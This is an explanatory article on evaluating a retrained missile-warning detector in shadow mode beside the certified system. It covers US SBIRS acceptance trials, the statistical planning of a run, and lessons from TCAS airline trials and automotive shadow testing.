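# Running a retrained missile-attack detector in shadow mode beside the certified system

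## What a shadow run is and why attack detectors are a hard case

A missile-warning system is the network of satellites, radars, software and people that a government uses to learn of incoming missiles. Part of it is a detector, software that takes in sensor data and reports a launch when the data look like one. As missiles and the decoys that travel with them change over the years, a detector tuned to the old ones gradually becomes less accurate. Engineers may then retrain it, which means adjusting it automatically on newer examples, and someone must decide whether the retrained version may replace the one the military has already certified.

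Running the new detector in *shadow mode* is one way to gather evidence for that decision. The new detector, or *candidate*, receives the same live sensor data as the *certified baseline*, the detector now approved for operational use. Engineers log the candidate's outputs, but no person or machine acts on them. Only the baseline has *operational authority*, which means that its reports count as official warnings and that people and machines respond to them. Giving that authority to the candidate is called *promotion*.

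Shadow mode suits a bank well because a bank sees thousands of the events it cares about, such as loan applications. An attack detector is a harder case because no nuclear missile attack has ever taken place, so it is difficult to work out what a log of ordinary months can show about readiness for one.

### How a launch becomes a warning

A burning rocket booster is hot enough to stand out against the Earth in infrared light. The United States has looked for that heat from space since 1970. Its main warning satellites sit in geosynchronous orbit, about 22,000 miles up, where each one keeps the same part of the globe in view, according to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Space Force has retired the last two first-generation satellites, according to Albon's *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (2026).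 Their successor is the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS).

Raw infrared images also contain clutter, and the software has to separate the plume from it. GAO describes the planned steps for a newer constellation that the Pentagon's Space Development Agency is building in low orbit. A processor on each satellite searches the raw images for possible targets. It links detections into a two-dimensional track, which records the object's position, motion across the field of view and brightness. The satellite sends this track to the ground as a standard message. Ground software forwards the message to military and intelligence users and combines tracks from satellites at different angles into a three-dimensional path. These steps must all run in near real time, and any of them could use a retrained component.

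Large ground radars supply a second kind of evidence. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain that cover the shortest routes over the pole, and others in Massachusetts, California and North Dakota. US warning must rest on more than one independent source, a requirement called dual phenomenology. Sunlit cloud might fool an infrared sensor, but it would not also produce a radar track of an incoming warhead.

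Crews at a warning centre assess the sensor data. If the signs of an attack seem credible, senior commanders and finally the president join a series of secure conference calls. Hays notes that an intercontinental missile may leave 15 to 30 minutes for all this, and a submarine-launched one only a few. With so little time, any fault in a new detector should be found before the detector is promoted.

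### What certification means for a detector that changes

SBIRS has nuclear certification, which Hays describes as a formal process meant to ensure that a system performs exactly as intended and passes no ambiguity, error or vulnerability into nuclear command, even during a crisis or an attack. The process also fits the system into the wider rules for running nuclear forces. The Pentagon keeps the detailed certification rules classified, so an outsider cannot look up how much of a detector engineers may change before they must recertify it.

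The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) places certification in civilian practice at the end of a long chain of safety work that starts with listing hazards and runs through design, testing and maintenance. Testers can check ordinary software against a written specification, but a learned component's only specification is its set of training examples, which never cover every possible input. Retraining therefore changes the specification along with the product, which is a good reason not to let an old certificate carry over to a new version by default.

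The decision will also recur. In 2025, an officer in charge of buying missile-warning sensors said that new ground software would arrive at least once a year (DefenseScoop, *Space Force embraces incremental approach to fielding new missile warning ground segment*). Each delivery goes through operational acceptance, in which the unit that will use the software formally takes it over from the developers. Daigle (2025), in *Space Force announces Operational Acceptance for SBIRS missile-warning system*, reported this step for the hardened version of the SBIRS ground system in April 2025. Nuclear certification is separate, and an announcement of operational acceptance does not establish it.

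### What is publicly known about machine learning in missile warning

No official statement from 2025 or 2026 discussed here describes a learned detector in certified use for warning of a nuclear attack. The most relevant new software is the data-processing software for FORGE, the ground system that will serve both SBIRS and its successors. The 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted it on 23 September 2025. Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, credited it with improved sensor processing, extended tracking and faster threat detection. Space Operations Command, which runs the warning units, cited greater accuracy and more automation. Neither announcement mentions machine learning, but this is weak evidence that the software doesn't use it, since press releases leave out a great deal and the program has reasons for discretion.

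US nuclear commanders have described the use of AI in nuclear systems as a future step. Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command "will use" artificial intelligence to speed up human decisions, and that a gap still had to be bridged before AI could enter the nuclear systems architecture. Hays, who quotes Cotton, considers it an open question how anyone could assure nuclear safety once learned tools help combine sensor data. Cotton's successor, Correll, has since said that AI will not replace humans for key decisions and that the country is "not where we need to be yet" in integrating new technology, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

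In September 2026, though, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for AI software that would merge satellite, radar and intelligence data into alerts with confidence scores, within five seconds of the data arriving and preferably within two. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) quotes the request, according to which existing tools struggle to "keep threat models current". Under the request, bidders should demonstrate significant gains in speed and accuracy over existing baseline systems. A shadow run is an obvious way to test such a claim on live data, but the request is for products and does not show what crews use today.

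Machine learning is already used in a different kind of missile warning system. BAE Systems advertises learned algorithms in the equipment that protects US Army helicopters, which triggers countermeasures on the aircraft when it detects a missile fired at them. This equipment does not provide strategic warning, though headlines can make it sound that way, and its use is not evidence that a learned detector has passed nuclear certification.

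### Launches are common and attacks are not

*Launch detection* means deciding that a particular signal is a missile or rocket launch. Real examples are common because space rockets go up several times a week, countries test their missiles, and recent wars have added many more launches. In the summer of 2016, eleven weeks were enough for the Air Force to observe a new SBIRS ground system against actual events, according to *SBIRS High*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). DOT&E also lists the 12-day war of 2025 between Israel and Iran among the real events in which US missile defenses showed new capabilities.

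*Attack characterization* is the next step, which uses many detections to decide whether an attack is under way, how large it is and what its targets are. There are no real examples of this for a nuclear attack, only false alarms. In 1979 an error with a training tape at NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command, led to a threat assessment conference, which Hays notes did not escalate to the next level. The right answer has been "no attack" in every case so far, so a program that always printed "no attack" would have a perfect record.

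Skill at the first task helps with the second but doesn't guarantee success at it. A large attack would probably look quite different from a busy week of launches. In Hays's scenario, ambiguous heat signals, intrusions into command networks and attempts to poison AI training data all come before the first missile flies. Many launches might follow close together, some from places where tests never happen, while the attacker tries to blind the satellites.

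Engineers call a mismatch between training data and later data *distribution shift*, and the National Academies describe a form of it that fits this case well. Statistical learning reaches a low overall error rate partly by accepting more errors on rare cases in exchange for fewer on common ones. If the rare cases then become common, errors climb. An attack would cause that change in minutes. Developers can add simulated attacks to the training data, but simulation differs from reality and so introduces another shift. They can also add an alarm for unfamiliar inputs, but they could test it only on the unfamiliar inputs they had thought of, and nobody can check before deployment whether those resemble the ones still to come.

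### How shadow mode differs from other tests

The software guide *Deploying Machine Learning Models in Shadow Mode* (2019) describes the standard arrangement. Both the old and new versions of the model receive live data, but the system uses the old version's outputs and only stores the new version's for analysis. In the guide's terms, a shadow run deploys the new version, which puts it on the working system, without releasing it, which would let its outputs affect people.

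The guide's worked example is a bank that builds one input to a credit model incorrectly. The model passes its tests, goes live and slightly overcharges thousands of borrowers for three months before anyone notices. In shadow mode, the bank could have compared the model's live inputs and outputs with those from development and found the fault without harming customers. A similar fault in missile warning might be an outdated calibration file for one satellite. Shadow running is good at catching such faults because they affect ordinary data, which are plentiful. The guide's second use for shadow mode is to check that a new version can handle the incoming load. This applies less well to missile warning, because a bank's busiest day comes round regularly, while a warning system's heaviest load would come during an attack.

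In *offline testing*, which happens earlier, engineers run the candidate on stored examples with known answers. They can repeat the test as often as they like and include any rare events they have. But they choose the examples, and a test environment seldom reproduces the data, traffic and hardware of the working system.

*Replay* feeds recorded sensor data to the detector as if it were live, in the original order and at the original pace. It runs much more of the real system than an offline test does, and it can include an unusual launch from ten years ago. However, a recording contains only past events, and the candidate may have trained on it.

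In a *limited release*, the new version handles a share of the real work, such as one loan application in twenty. This shows what happens when people act on its answers, which a shadow run cannot show. But a limited release is too dangerous for missile warning. If the candidate alone monitored one satellite's data or one stretch of ocean, the country would miss any launch the candidate failed to detect there.

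The US military has a practice similar to shadow mode called a *trial period*, in which a new system is used operationally before formal acceptance. The 2016 evaluation of SBIRS took place during one, while the old ground system kept running in parallel. The term "operational use" suggests that a trial period can give a new system more standing than a shadow run would. According to DOT&E, the testers combined observation of actual events with playbacks of recorded ones and simulated sensor data from accredited models, which officials had approved for the purpose. Only the observation of actual events resembles a shadow run. Anyone reading a claim that a detector "performed well in parallel operation" therefore needs to know how much of the performance came from each source.

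### Four possible pairs of answers

For any stretch of sensor data, each detector either reports a launch or does not. That gives four combinations.

| | Baseline reports a launch | Baseline reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate reports a launch** | Both report | Candidate only |
| **Candidate reports nothing** | Baseline only | Neither |

"Candidate only" and "baseline only" results are *disagreements*, and most of the work in a shadow run is investigating them. Each one gives analysts a time and place to check against other evidence to find out which detector was right. In a "candidate only" case, the candidate may have detected a dim launch that the baseline missed, or it may have raised a *false alarm*, a report of a launch when there was none.

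Agreement between the detectors is less informative than it looks. When both report a launch, it is usually real, but the same glint of sunlight could trigger both. The warning crew will probably catch that error anyway, because they have to assess the baseline's official report.

The "neither" outcome covers almost the whole run, since most of the time nothing is launching. It also includes every *common miss*, a real event that both detectors fail to report. A common miss creates no disagreement, so the comparison does not reveal it. The detectors can easily miss the same event because both work from the same images, and a plume too faint for the sensor is absent from both inputs. GAO warns that current warning satellites cannot easily detect, identify or track some of the hypersonic weapons now in development, which fly fast and low and can manoeuvre. Training can add to the overlap. If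 engineers used the baseline's past reports to label the candidate's examples, they trained the candidate to repeat the baseline's misses.

Analysts can find some of the launches that both detectors missed by checking the log against a list of launches compiled from sources that don't depend on either detector, such as published space-launch schedules, radar tracks and other governments' announcements of missile tests.

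## Deciding what the run must show and how long it should last

Before a shadow run begins, the team in charge should write down what the log must contain for the candidate to pass. Otherwise, the developers and the warning crews could read the same log and reach opposite verdicts.

### Turning "ready" into claims

A useful plan breaks the question of readiness into claims that the team could disprove from the log. Each claim needs a *measure* (the quantity the team will compute), a *pass mark* (the value the candidate must reach) and a *stopping rule* (the condition that ends data collection). The team can test four claims with sensor data from ordinary months.

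| Claim | Measure | Pass mark | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interfaces work | Share of sensor messages the candidate reads, and share of its own messages that the receiving software can use | All of them, with an explanation for every exception | Every satellite, ground link and type of restart on a list has come up |
| Timing is met | Delay between the arrival of data and the candidate's report | Slowest report within a stated limit | The run has included a set number of busy periods |
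| False alarms are no worse | False alarms per month from each detector | Candidate's rate exceeds the baseline's by no more than a stated margin | A fixed date |
| Known launches are still detected | Share of launches on an independent list that the candidate reports | A minimum share, and no unexplained miss of a launch that the baseline reported | A fixed number of launches of each listed type |

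The retrained detector could average a two-second delay even if one report took a minute, so the timing claim should cover the slowest reports. To claim that its false-alarm rate is "no worse" than the certified system's, the team must state how large an increase it would tolerate, because no finite log can show that two rates are exactly equal. A smaller margin requires a longer run.

Meeting one claim can also make another harder to meet. A detector typically computes a score for each signal and reports a launch when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dim launches but causes more false alarms. A candidate could meet the false-alarm claim at one threshold and the launch claim at another, but not both at any one threshold. The plan should therefore fix one threshold and one version of the software for the whole run. If engineers retrain the candidate halfway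 through, the count should start again, because the earlier results came from a different detector.

None of the four claims is about attacks. The plan should say so and name the other evidence, such as simulated attacks, needed to support claims about them. Otherwise, someone who reads only that the candidate "met all criteria" may assume the criteria covered attacks.

### Why choosing afterwards misleads

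Letting the team choose when to stop after seeing results can double the candidate's chance of looking better than the baseline, even when the two detectors are equally good. Suppose each new false alarm is like a fair coin toss, equally likely to come from either detector. If the team decides in advance to compare them after ten false alarms, the candidate will have fewer than the baseline about 38 percent of the time. If the team instead checks after every false alarm and may stop as soon as the candidate has fewer, it will be able to stop within the first ten about 75 percent of the time.

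Choosing the measure late has a similar effect. An analyst can divide the log by satellite, region, month or type of background. If 20 independent comparisons each have a 5 percent chance of favouring the candidate by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. Decisions to exclude data are harder to check because there is often a good reason for them. It may be fair to drop a week in which one satellite had a calibration fault, but the team is more likely to look for such a fault if most of the candidate's false alarms fell in that week.

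Under a plan, the team can still learn from surprises by reporting an unplanned finding as something to test in the next run. The plan can also include a rule that ends the run early for failure, such as when the candidate misses an obvious launch. Unlike stopping early for success, this makes it harder for a poor candidate to pass.

### What the Space Force fixes in advance

US rules already require some of this planning. They appear in *HQ CFC Guidance Memorandum to SPFI 13-604_SPOCSUP, System Acceptance, 2 May 2025* (2026), from Combat Forces Command, formerly Space Operations Command. Each new system has an acceptance plan that sets the length of the trial period and its entry and exit criteria. A review panel normally meets before the trial and at its end. The crew must have a procedure for falling back to the old system, and the memorandum that opens the trial records how long the fallback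 takes. For a low-risk change, the trial may last only 72 hours.

The standard criteria for modifying an existing system include "acceptable levels of effectiveness, suitability, and performance" and no degradation of the mission. The rules leave it to each plan to define "acceptable" with numbers. If the plan doesn't, officials can set the pass mark after seeing the results.

If a system misses a criterion, the official in charge can reject it or accept it with a *lien*, a written record of the defect that names an owner and a date for the repair. The 2026 memorandum gives a sample lien for a system that was required to track at least 1,000 objects but froze when it had to display more than 500 friendly units. Recording a lien is more honest than quietly lowering the pass mark. But accepting an attack detector with a lien on its performance under heavy load would leave it defective in the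 situation it exists to handle.

These rules are also unclear about retraining. They require an acceptance decision for a change that enhances performance, but not for routine maintenance that preserves established performance, such as version patching. Retraining should count as a modification because it can alter the answer to any input, including inputs that the old version handled well. Engineers could still present it as maintenance, since it restores lost accuracy.

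### SBIRS Block 10: the new system in the lead

Block 10, the SBIRS ground system that the Air Force evaluated in 2016, took over its work in stages. Faul, in *SBIRS Block 10 overcomes hurdles to secure future ops at Buckley*, describes how crews first moved control of one satellite to the new operations floor, then tried one satellite of each other type, then larger groups, and finally the whole constellation. In January 2016 they ran everything from the new floor for 14 days. This was the first time the floor had sent live mission messages, according to Space and Missile Systems Center's *New SBIRS ground system celebrates final development capstone* (2016).

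Control of the satellites moved permanently in March. Faul writes that mission operations followed in June and that a five-month trial period then began. The dedicated operational test ran during that period, from 12 June to 30 August. It started at the main station and shifted to the backup on 16 July, according to Buckley Space Force Base's *New SBIRS ground system enters into dedicated operational testing*. The Air Force accepted the system on 2 December, according to Los Angeles Air Force Base's *New SBIRS Block 10 Ground System achieves operational acceptance* (2016).

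Together, these accounts and the DOT&E report suggest that Block 10 had operational authority during its trial while the old system kept running beside it, which is close to the reverse of shadow mode. The accounts don't settle the matter, because none specifies which system's reports counted as official warning on a given day.

A trial that gives the new software authority also tests the crew, who may correct the software's mistakes before they do harm, whereas a shadow run measures only the detector's output. Both need staff. Faul reports that running two floors at once put a heavy workload on the squadron, which went from five crews on eight-hour shifts to four crews on twelve-hour shifts. A shadow run needs no second crew, but someone has to investigate the detector's disagreements with the certified system.

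A plan that mixes real events with simulations and playbacks, as Block 10's did, needs a separate pass mark for each kind of evidence. With a single overall score, hundreds of easy playbacks could outweigh a few missed real launches. The two organisations judging Block 10 also planned to use partly different data. According to Space and Missile Systems Center's *Command and control of SBIRS and DSP satellites successfully transferred*, both would draw on an earlier phase of integrated testing, but the test centre would add its dedicated evaluation and Air Force Space Command would add the trial period. A plan should therefore list each decision and the data that will be used to make it.

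### Trials that left problems open

An earlier SBIRS release needed two trials. The first ran from 27 September to 27 November 2012, according to DOT&E's *SBIRS* entry for fiscal year 2012. During the test periods, the system detected and reported every missile event, real or simulated. The testers still found a deficiency in its *suitability*, which covers matters such as reliability and maintenance, and the Air Force planned to run another trial after the repair. That trial ran from 15 April to 17 May 2013, and the release was accepted on the last day, according to DOT&E's *SBIRS* entry for the following year. In August 2013, US Strategic Command separately certified the new satellite and ground system for attack warning.

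Repeating the trial after the repair was sensible, because the first trial had tested a system with the defect in it. The perfect detection record is hard to interpret, because the public entries don't give the number of events. The record would be perfect whether the system had detected all of three launches or all of three hundred.

The plan should specify beforehand which thresholds are binding, because a system can miss some and still be accepted. Block 20, the next upgrade after Block 10, is an example. Its dedicated test ran from 8 April to 12 July 2019. Initial reviews found that it performed well but missed the thresholds for some operational measures, according to DOT&E's *SBIRS* entry for fiscal year 2019. The Air Force had also been unable to imitate some emerging threats during the test. It accepted Block 20 on 29 August, while DOT&E was still evaluating the data. That may have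 been the right decision, since the missed thresholds could have been minor and the new software was built to detect dimmer targets.

### Which system had authority in other trials

At Beale Air Force Base in California, a test squadron finished the first operational test of the early-warning radar's new computers on 7 May 2019. A 30-day trial period followed, and Air Force Space Command accepted the system on 6 June. Newell, in *Missile warning radars see modern equipment installed*, writes that contractors had to build a switch to change quickly between the old and new equipment because the radars work around the clock. The two systems therefore seem to have taken turns, with the new one in charge part of the time, but Newell doesn't say which was in charge during the 30 days.

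Accounts of other trials give less detail. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported an earlier upgrade of the radar at Thule in Greenland, where a crew worked a first shift on the new system and expected a trial of a few months. SBIRS release 23-1 completed a trial period before its acceptance in 2024, but the announcement in SatNews does not give the trial's length. Space Systems Command's *USSF reinforces resilience of National missile warning architecture* announces the acceptance of the mobile ground system on 25 April 2025 but does not mention a trial period.

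| System | Trial period | Did the new system have authority? |
|---|---|---|
| SBIRS release, 2012–13 | Two months, then about one month | Unclear |
| SBIRS Block 10, 2016 | Five months | Probably, with the old system still running |
| Beale radar, 2019 | 30 days | Unclear, possibly in turns |
| SBIRS release 23-1, 2024 | Unknown length | Unclear |
| Mobile ground system, 2025 | None mentioned | Unclear |

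None of these trials was clearly a shadow run, so their lengths are weak precedents for one. The length needed also depends on the type of change. The Beale upgrade mainly replaced ageing computers, and release 23-1 moved old software onto new machines. After such changes, the new system should mostly give the same answers as the old one, and an unexpected difference is probably a fault. Retraining is meant to change some of a detector's answers, and judging whether those changes are improvements takes longer.

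The newest American case is a better model in that it treated a radar's functions separately. The Space Force accepted the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska on 4 December 2025, the day its trial period ended, according to SatNews' *US Space Force Combat Forces Command Declares Operational Acceptance* (2025). The acceptance covered only missile warning, and ExecutiveGov reported that acceptance of the space-tracking function would wait for further trials. The plan for a retrained detector could likewise assess launch detection and attack characterization separately, so that success at one doesn't count as success at the other.

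Russia has a stage for missile-warning systems called "experimental combat duty". In August 2022 the chief designer of its warning system said that the upgraded system had entered this stage after finishing state tests the year before (TASS, *Russia’s upgraded missile early warning system goes on experimental combat duty*). The name suggests a stage between testing and full service, but it doesn't show whether commanders would act on a warning from the system. The length varies widely. A radar near St Petersburg began experimental duty in December 2006 and full combat duty just over five years later, in February 2012, while reports in 2014 put the experimental period for a radar in Kaliningrad at about three months.

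### Cheyenne Mountain and the gaps between subsystems

The upgrade of NORAD's command centre inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, shows the risk of testing a component alone. In 1981 the Air Force began replacing the centre's computers through five separate purchases. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1992) found that each subsystem had its own specification and that no overall design set out how the five would work together.

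Two years later, the Air Force had declared three of the subsystems initially operational, although its own test centre found that none of them met users' requirements. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1994) reports that the subsystem for relaying warning messages was often too slow and sometimes failed to pass them on. The Air Force had to keep the old computers running beside the new ones until the new subsystems could pass their tests. This parallel operation cost an extra $22 million a year and had no fixed end date.

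Some of the most serious faults lay between the subsystems. One subsystem needed to send space-surveillance data at 30 frames per second to another that could process only three, so data arrived late or disappeared. GAO had first pointed out the mismatch in 1988. Another fault affected warnings from multiple sensors. Each sensor that identifies a threat sends its own message, and several messages increase confidence that the threat is real. Under certain circumstances, the new software could mistake these messages for duplicates and discard all but one.

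A large attack would probably make both kinds of fault worse, because many sensors would report at once. A shadow run that records only the candidate's own output could miss these faults. To test the interface claim, the run should therefore include a copy of the software that would receive the candidate's messages, and the timing claim should cover the whole path from the sensor to the crew's display. The Air Force declared the Cheyenne Mountain upgrade operational in 1998, 11 years late. The Pentagon determined that same year that some of the parts were still not well integrated, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006).

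### Choosing the length

The team can define the length of a run by the calendar, by the number of events or by the range of conditions.

A fixed number of days is the easiest limit to plan around, and it prevents anyone from ending the run when the results happen to look good. But a 30-day run might include many launches or few, and it covers only one season.

Basing the run's length on a count of events ties it more closely to the evidence. If the claim is about launches from submarines, the run can continue until it has included a set number of them. But raw counts can mislead because launches often come in clusters. A hundred launches in one week of a war provide less evidence than a hundred spread over a year if they involve the same few missile types, fired from the same area under the same sky conditions. The run may also never reach the required count, since some types of launch are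 rare and a good detector may produce hardly any false alarms to count.

Requiring the run to cover a list of conditions guards against a run that is long but monotonous. For satellites, the list should include the angle of the sun. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit passes through the Earth's shadow around midnight for several weeks on either side of each equinox. Shortly before and after each passage, the sun is close to the edge of the Earth in the sensor's view, and stray light is more likely to get in. Block 10's dedicated test, from mid-June to the end of August, did not include an equinox, but the integrated testing earlier that year and the five-month trial both did.

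The list should also include equipment conditions, such as restarts, lost satellites and a move to the backup station. Combat Forces Command's template for an acceptance plan gives such a move as an example, and Block 10's testers made one. Outages are easier to arrange in shadow mode than in a trial where the candidate has authority, because engineers can cut off the candidate's data from one satellite for a week while the baseline still receives everything.

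The best stopping rule continues the run until a minimum date has passed, enough launches of each type have occurred and every condition on the list has come up. The rule also needs a final date. If that date arrives first, the team should mark the unfinished claims as "not shown" rather than passed or failed.

A full year would cover every season, but the Space Force expects new ground software at least once a year, so the next version might arrive before the run finished. Half a year is a reasonable compromise if the team chooses the dates well. A run from mid-June to late December includes both solstices and an equinox, so it covers the sun's full range of seasonal angles. It would miss late winter and spring weather, but recordings from those months could fill part of the gap if the candidate did not train on them.

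## Deciding who sees the candidate's output, with examples from aviation and driving

The plan should also name who may see the candidate's output during the run. In shadow mode nobody acts on that output, but people who have seen an alert can't easily behave as if they hadn't. The team can hide the output from everyone until the run ends, show it only to analysts, or display it to the duty crew with a notice that it has no authority.

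### What each choice gains and spoils

Hiding the candidate's output protects the comparison best. The crew works as it would without the candidate, so the log records the certified system's normal performance. Engineers cannot adjust the candidate in response to its mistakes, and managers cannot end the run after a good week. But hiding the output also hides faults. If the candidate loses its feed from one satellite on the second day, the team may not find out for six months. Evidence is also lost, because crews forget what they saw and other organisations delete recordings that could have settled a disagreement. Automatic checks can alert engineers when messages stop arriving or delays grow, without revealing what the candidate detected.

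Analysts who see the output during the run can investigate each disagreement while the evidence is fresh. In nuclear-test monitoring, analysts were also the first to see a new detector's output. However, they risk letting the candidate's alerts direct their search. An analyst who receives an alert will look hard for a faint plume and may find one, but nobody looks as hard at the hours without alerts from the candidate. The candidate then gets credit for the dim launches it found, while those it missed stay undiscovered. An alert can also influence how an analyst reads an ambiguous image. The team can limit both effects by mixing images from either detector's alerts with images from quiet periods and giving them to analysts unlabelled.

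If the candidate alone reported a large attack, analysts watching its output live would have to decide whether to call the warning crew. Calling would give an uncertified detector operational authority during a possible attack, while keeping quiet might mean withholding a true warning. Delaying the output by several hours removes this dilemma, because any missiles would have landed by then. Most of the evidence needed to judge a disagreement between the two systems would still be available, so the analysts would lose little by waiting.

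Showing the output to the duty crew tests whether the alerts are clear, arrive in time and leave people free to do their other work. It also distorts the comparison between the two systems more than any other option. A crew prompted by the candidate might look again at a faint signal and report a launch they would otherwise have dismissed, which would make the certified system look better than it is. They might also come to rely on the candidate and give too little attention to a doubtful report from the certified system when the candidate raises no alert.

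Showing crews the candidate's alerts creates another risk. US warning must rest on independent sources, and a tired crew may mistake alerts on two screens for independent confirmation, even though both detectors read the same infrared images.

### TCAS II: a trial hidden from the pilots

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which warns pilots about other aircraft. It sends radio signals to nearby planes' *transponders*, the units that answer air traffic control radar, and works out each plane's distance and height from the replies. A *traffic advisory* points out a plane that may come too close. If the danger grows, a *resolution advisory* tells the pilot how to change or limit the plane's climb or descent. Like an attack detector, TCAS II has to catch a very rare event without constant false alarms.

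In the first airline trial of the collision-avoidance system TCAS, from November 1981 to March 1982, two Piedmont Airlines Boeing 727s carried an early version on passenger flights. The display was at the observer's seat, out of the pilots' sight, according to *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS) Third Symposium* (1982), the proceedings of a conference held by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The planes flew 928 hours with the equipment, and observers were aboard for 131 of them. For the other 86 percent of the time, the equipment only recorded data, with nobody watching the display.

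The trial's ordinary flights exposed a fault in the equipment, which raised alerts about planes on the ground even though its designers had blocked resolution advisories whenever the airliner was below 500 feet. Excluding those alerts, it issued 25 resolution advisories, or one every 37 hours, and a traffic advisory about every five hours. Seven of the traffic advisories came from a single holding pattern near Chicago, so the count overstates the variety of situations. The FAA judged the alert rate acceptable. To remove the ground alerts, it planned to compare each plane's reported altitude with a reading from the airliner's radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground.

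In every resolution advisory the observers witnessed, the crew could see the other plane, which the recordings alone could not have shown. Pilots would therefore sometimes receive a correct instruction that they knew was unnecessary, and might reasonably ignore it. TCAS II had been designed to signal to simpler units in other planes whether it would pass above or below them. The observers' finding led the FAA to drop that message, since the pilot might do the opposite.

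At one resolution advisory every 37 hours, the observers could expect to see only three or four in 131 hours. Some watched the display all day without seeing anything. The FAA concluded that experience was accumulating too slowly and planned to install 10 to 18 units at two or three airlines. A missile-warning team could not gain experience faster by running more copies of the candidate, because they would all be monitoring the same launches.

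### What the hidden trial could not test

A hidden trial cannot show whether people will understand an alert. In 1983 the FAA flew a newer TCAS II prototype in its Boeing 727 with 13 invited pilots (Rehmann, 1986, *Comprehensive Test and Evaluation of the Dalmo Victor TCAS II Industry Prototype*). Some of the spoken instructions began with "don't" or "limit", followed by "climb" or "descend". Pilots missed the opening word and tried to manoeuvre in the wrong direction. The advice was correct, so a log of the computer's output would have recorded a success. The team changed the spoken phrase to "limit vertical rate" and the display's direction arrows from red to green.

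Other tests in this programme found faults in the software itself. The manufacturer ran about 1,100 simulated encounters and found errors that the flight tests had missed. Then, on a demonstration tour of five cities, the software that was supposed to recognise planes on the ground failed because of uneven terrain around Seattle's airport. Piedmont's routes had revealed the problem of ground alerts, but not this weakness in the solution. Rehmann reports that analysts found a setting that could handle height differences of up to 400 feet. If a missile-warning team's repair works over one background, such as desert, it likewise needs testing over others.

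Piedmont's pilots could see and use the display only in the second phase, an evaluation on one Boeing 727. *Operational Findings from a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) Evaluation* (Tillotson, 1988) describes this phase, which ran from March 1987 to January 1988 and covered about 1,200 flying hours. It was no longer shadow mode, because pilots could act on the alerts. But they could do so only in weather clear enough to fly by sight, which gave them a chance to check the advice by looking out of the window. A missile-warning crew has no equivalent check. It can compare an infrared alert with radar, but for some launches the radar evidence arrives only after several minutes.

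The decision to adopt TCAS II came before the second phase of the trial was over. Piedmont ordered 81 units in November 1987, according to GAO's *Air Safety*, and on 30 December a new law required the system on all airliners with more than 30 seats within four years. At that point, no airline had used TCAS units in regular service that could coordinate manoeuvres with units on other planes. Congress had reason to hurry, since an airliner and a private plane had collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. But after December the trial could only improve the design, because adoption was settled. A shadow run would likewise lose much of its value if officials committed to the candidate before the run ended.

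### Pilots who used a display they were told not to follow

Showing the candidate's output to the crew depends on them obeying an instruction not to act on it. *Human Factors Aspects of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Tuttell, 1988) examined this with eight airline crews in a Boeing 727 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Researchers had thoroughly briefed the crews that the traffic display was for information only and that they should make evasive manoeuvres only after a resolution advisory. Seven of the eight crews manoeuvred in response to the traffic display anyway, 14 times in all. Typically, a crew was descending towards another plane and slowed the descent or levelled off early.

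One crew's display showed a plane directly ahead. They levelled off while it was still four miles away, decided that it was flying in the same direction, and continued their descent behind it. Their manoeuvre removed the conflict, so the system never issued a resolution advisory and nobody could learn whether its advice would have been good. In another case, a pilot added power to level off and the system then issued an instruction to climb, so the pilot's action may have affected the advice.

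Tuttell describes these crews' manoeuvres as successful, and the manoeuvres caused only small deviations from air traffic control clearances. In separate flight tests reported at the FAA symposium, pilots changed height by about 200 feet in response to the traffic display, and each change increased the separation between the planes. Competent people use the information in front of them, so this kind of contamination is hard to prevent by giving orders. However, the simulator sessions contained many staged conflicts, so the rate of 14 manoeuvres among eight crews cannot be applied to ordinary flights.

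The candidate's display could change how a warning crew handled events, though it would not remove events from the log as the traffic display did, because the crew cannot prevent a missile launch. A crew that had seen the candidate's alert might ask a radar site for data earlier or forward a baseline report with more confidence. Analysts could not then tell how the crew would have performed with the baseline alone.

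During the live run, it is therefore best to show the output to analysts after a delay and keep it from the duty crew. The team can separately study how people respond to the alerts, using off-duty crews in a training room with recorded launches and simulated attacks. The TCAS II programme followed a similar order. The hidden trial measured the alert rate without influence from the pilots, the test flights then improved the wording, and airline crews got the display only after that.

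### Silent drivers and the open-loop problem

Carmakers use shadow mode to test both detection software and driving software, and the results mean different things. In 2019 Tesla engineers described a detection program that ran silently in customers' cars and predicted when a car in the next lane was about to cut in. A few moments after each prediction, the cameras showed whether the other car had moved over. Tesla could then collect the missed cut-ins and false alarms and use them for retraining.

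This works well because the correct answer soon becomes clear without further investigation. The same is sometimes true in missile warning, as when a faint signal grows into a bright track that confirms an early report, but a plume that stays faint never shows whether the report was right.

Software that steers and brakes is harder to judge. Engineers can compare what it would have done with what the human driver did, and save the moments when the two differ. But the driver is not always right, and two different choices may both be safe, such as passing a parked van on a narrow street or waiting behind it.

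A deeper difficulty is the *open-loop problem*. In a *closed loop*, a controller's output affects its next input. If it steers too far left, the next camera image shows the car too far left, and the controller must recover. In an *open loop*, the output has no effect. The human driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the silent controller always receives images from a well-placed car. It may make the same small error a hundred times without having to recover from it. Mileage, the usual measure in arguments about driving safety, does not solve this, because even a million silent miles would contain none of the situations that the controller's own mistakes would have caused.

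Open-loop testing can also make a controller look worse than it is. Suppose the software would have slowed gently for a distant queue of traffic, but the human driver keeps going. Three seconds later, the software calls for hard braking, and the log records an alarming disagreement that would not have happened if the software had been driving.

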